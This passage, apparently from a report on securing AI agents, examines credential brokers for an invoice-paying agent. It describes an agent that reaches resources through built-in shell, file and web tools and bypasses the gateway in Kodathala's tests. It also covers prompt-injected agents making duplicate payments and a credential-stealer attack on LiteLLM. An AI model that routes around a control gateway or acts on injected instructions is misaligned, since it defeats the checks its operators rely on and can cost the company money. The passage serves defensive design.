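A broker that checks only the account and amount would, like a narrow grant, let a manipulated agent pay a genuine supplier twice. It could compare invoice numbers to catch the duplicate, but it can't verify that the company received the goods. Kenney and colleagues scored risks by their own judgement on a scale up to 25. They estimated that their vault reduced the risk from prompt injection from 25 to 12, but the risk from a connection with excessive permissions only from 20 to 15, because hiding a key doesn't reduce its permissions.

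The broker also protects nothing if the agent can do the same thing another way. In Kodathala's tests with two agent runtimes, the model used built-in shell, file and web tools and never called the gateway. Kodathala provides a program that checks for such tools, along with a network configuration that makes the gateway the only route out. For the invoice agent, the company should revoke the old payment key after moving to the broker. Otherwise, a forgotten copy in a configuration file would still give direct access to the payment service.

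Finally, the broker collects credentials in one place. In March 2026, attackers inserted a credential stealer into published packages of LiteLLM, a gateway that holds companies' keys for many model providers. Hartman reports that the campaign took an estimated 300 gigabytes or more of compressed credentials and affected about 500,000 corporate identities. The stealer searched whole machines, so the gateway's own keys were only part of the loss. A company can reduce what one break-in exposes by giving the finance department a separate broker that holds only that department's keys.
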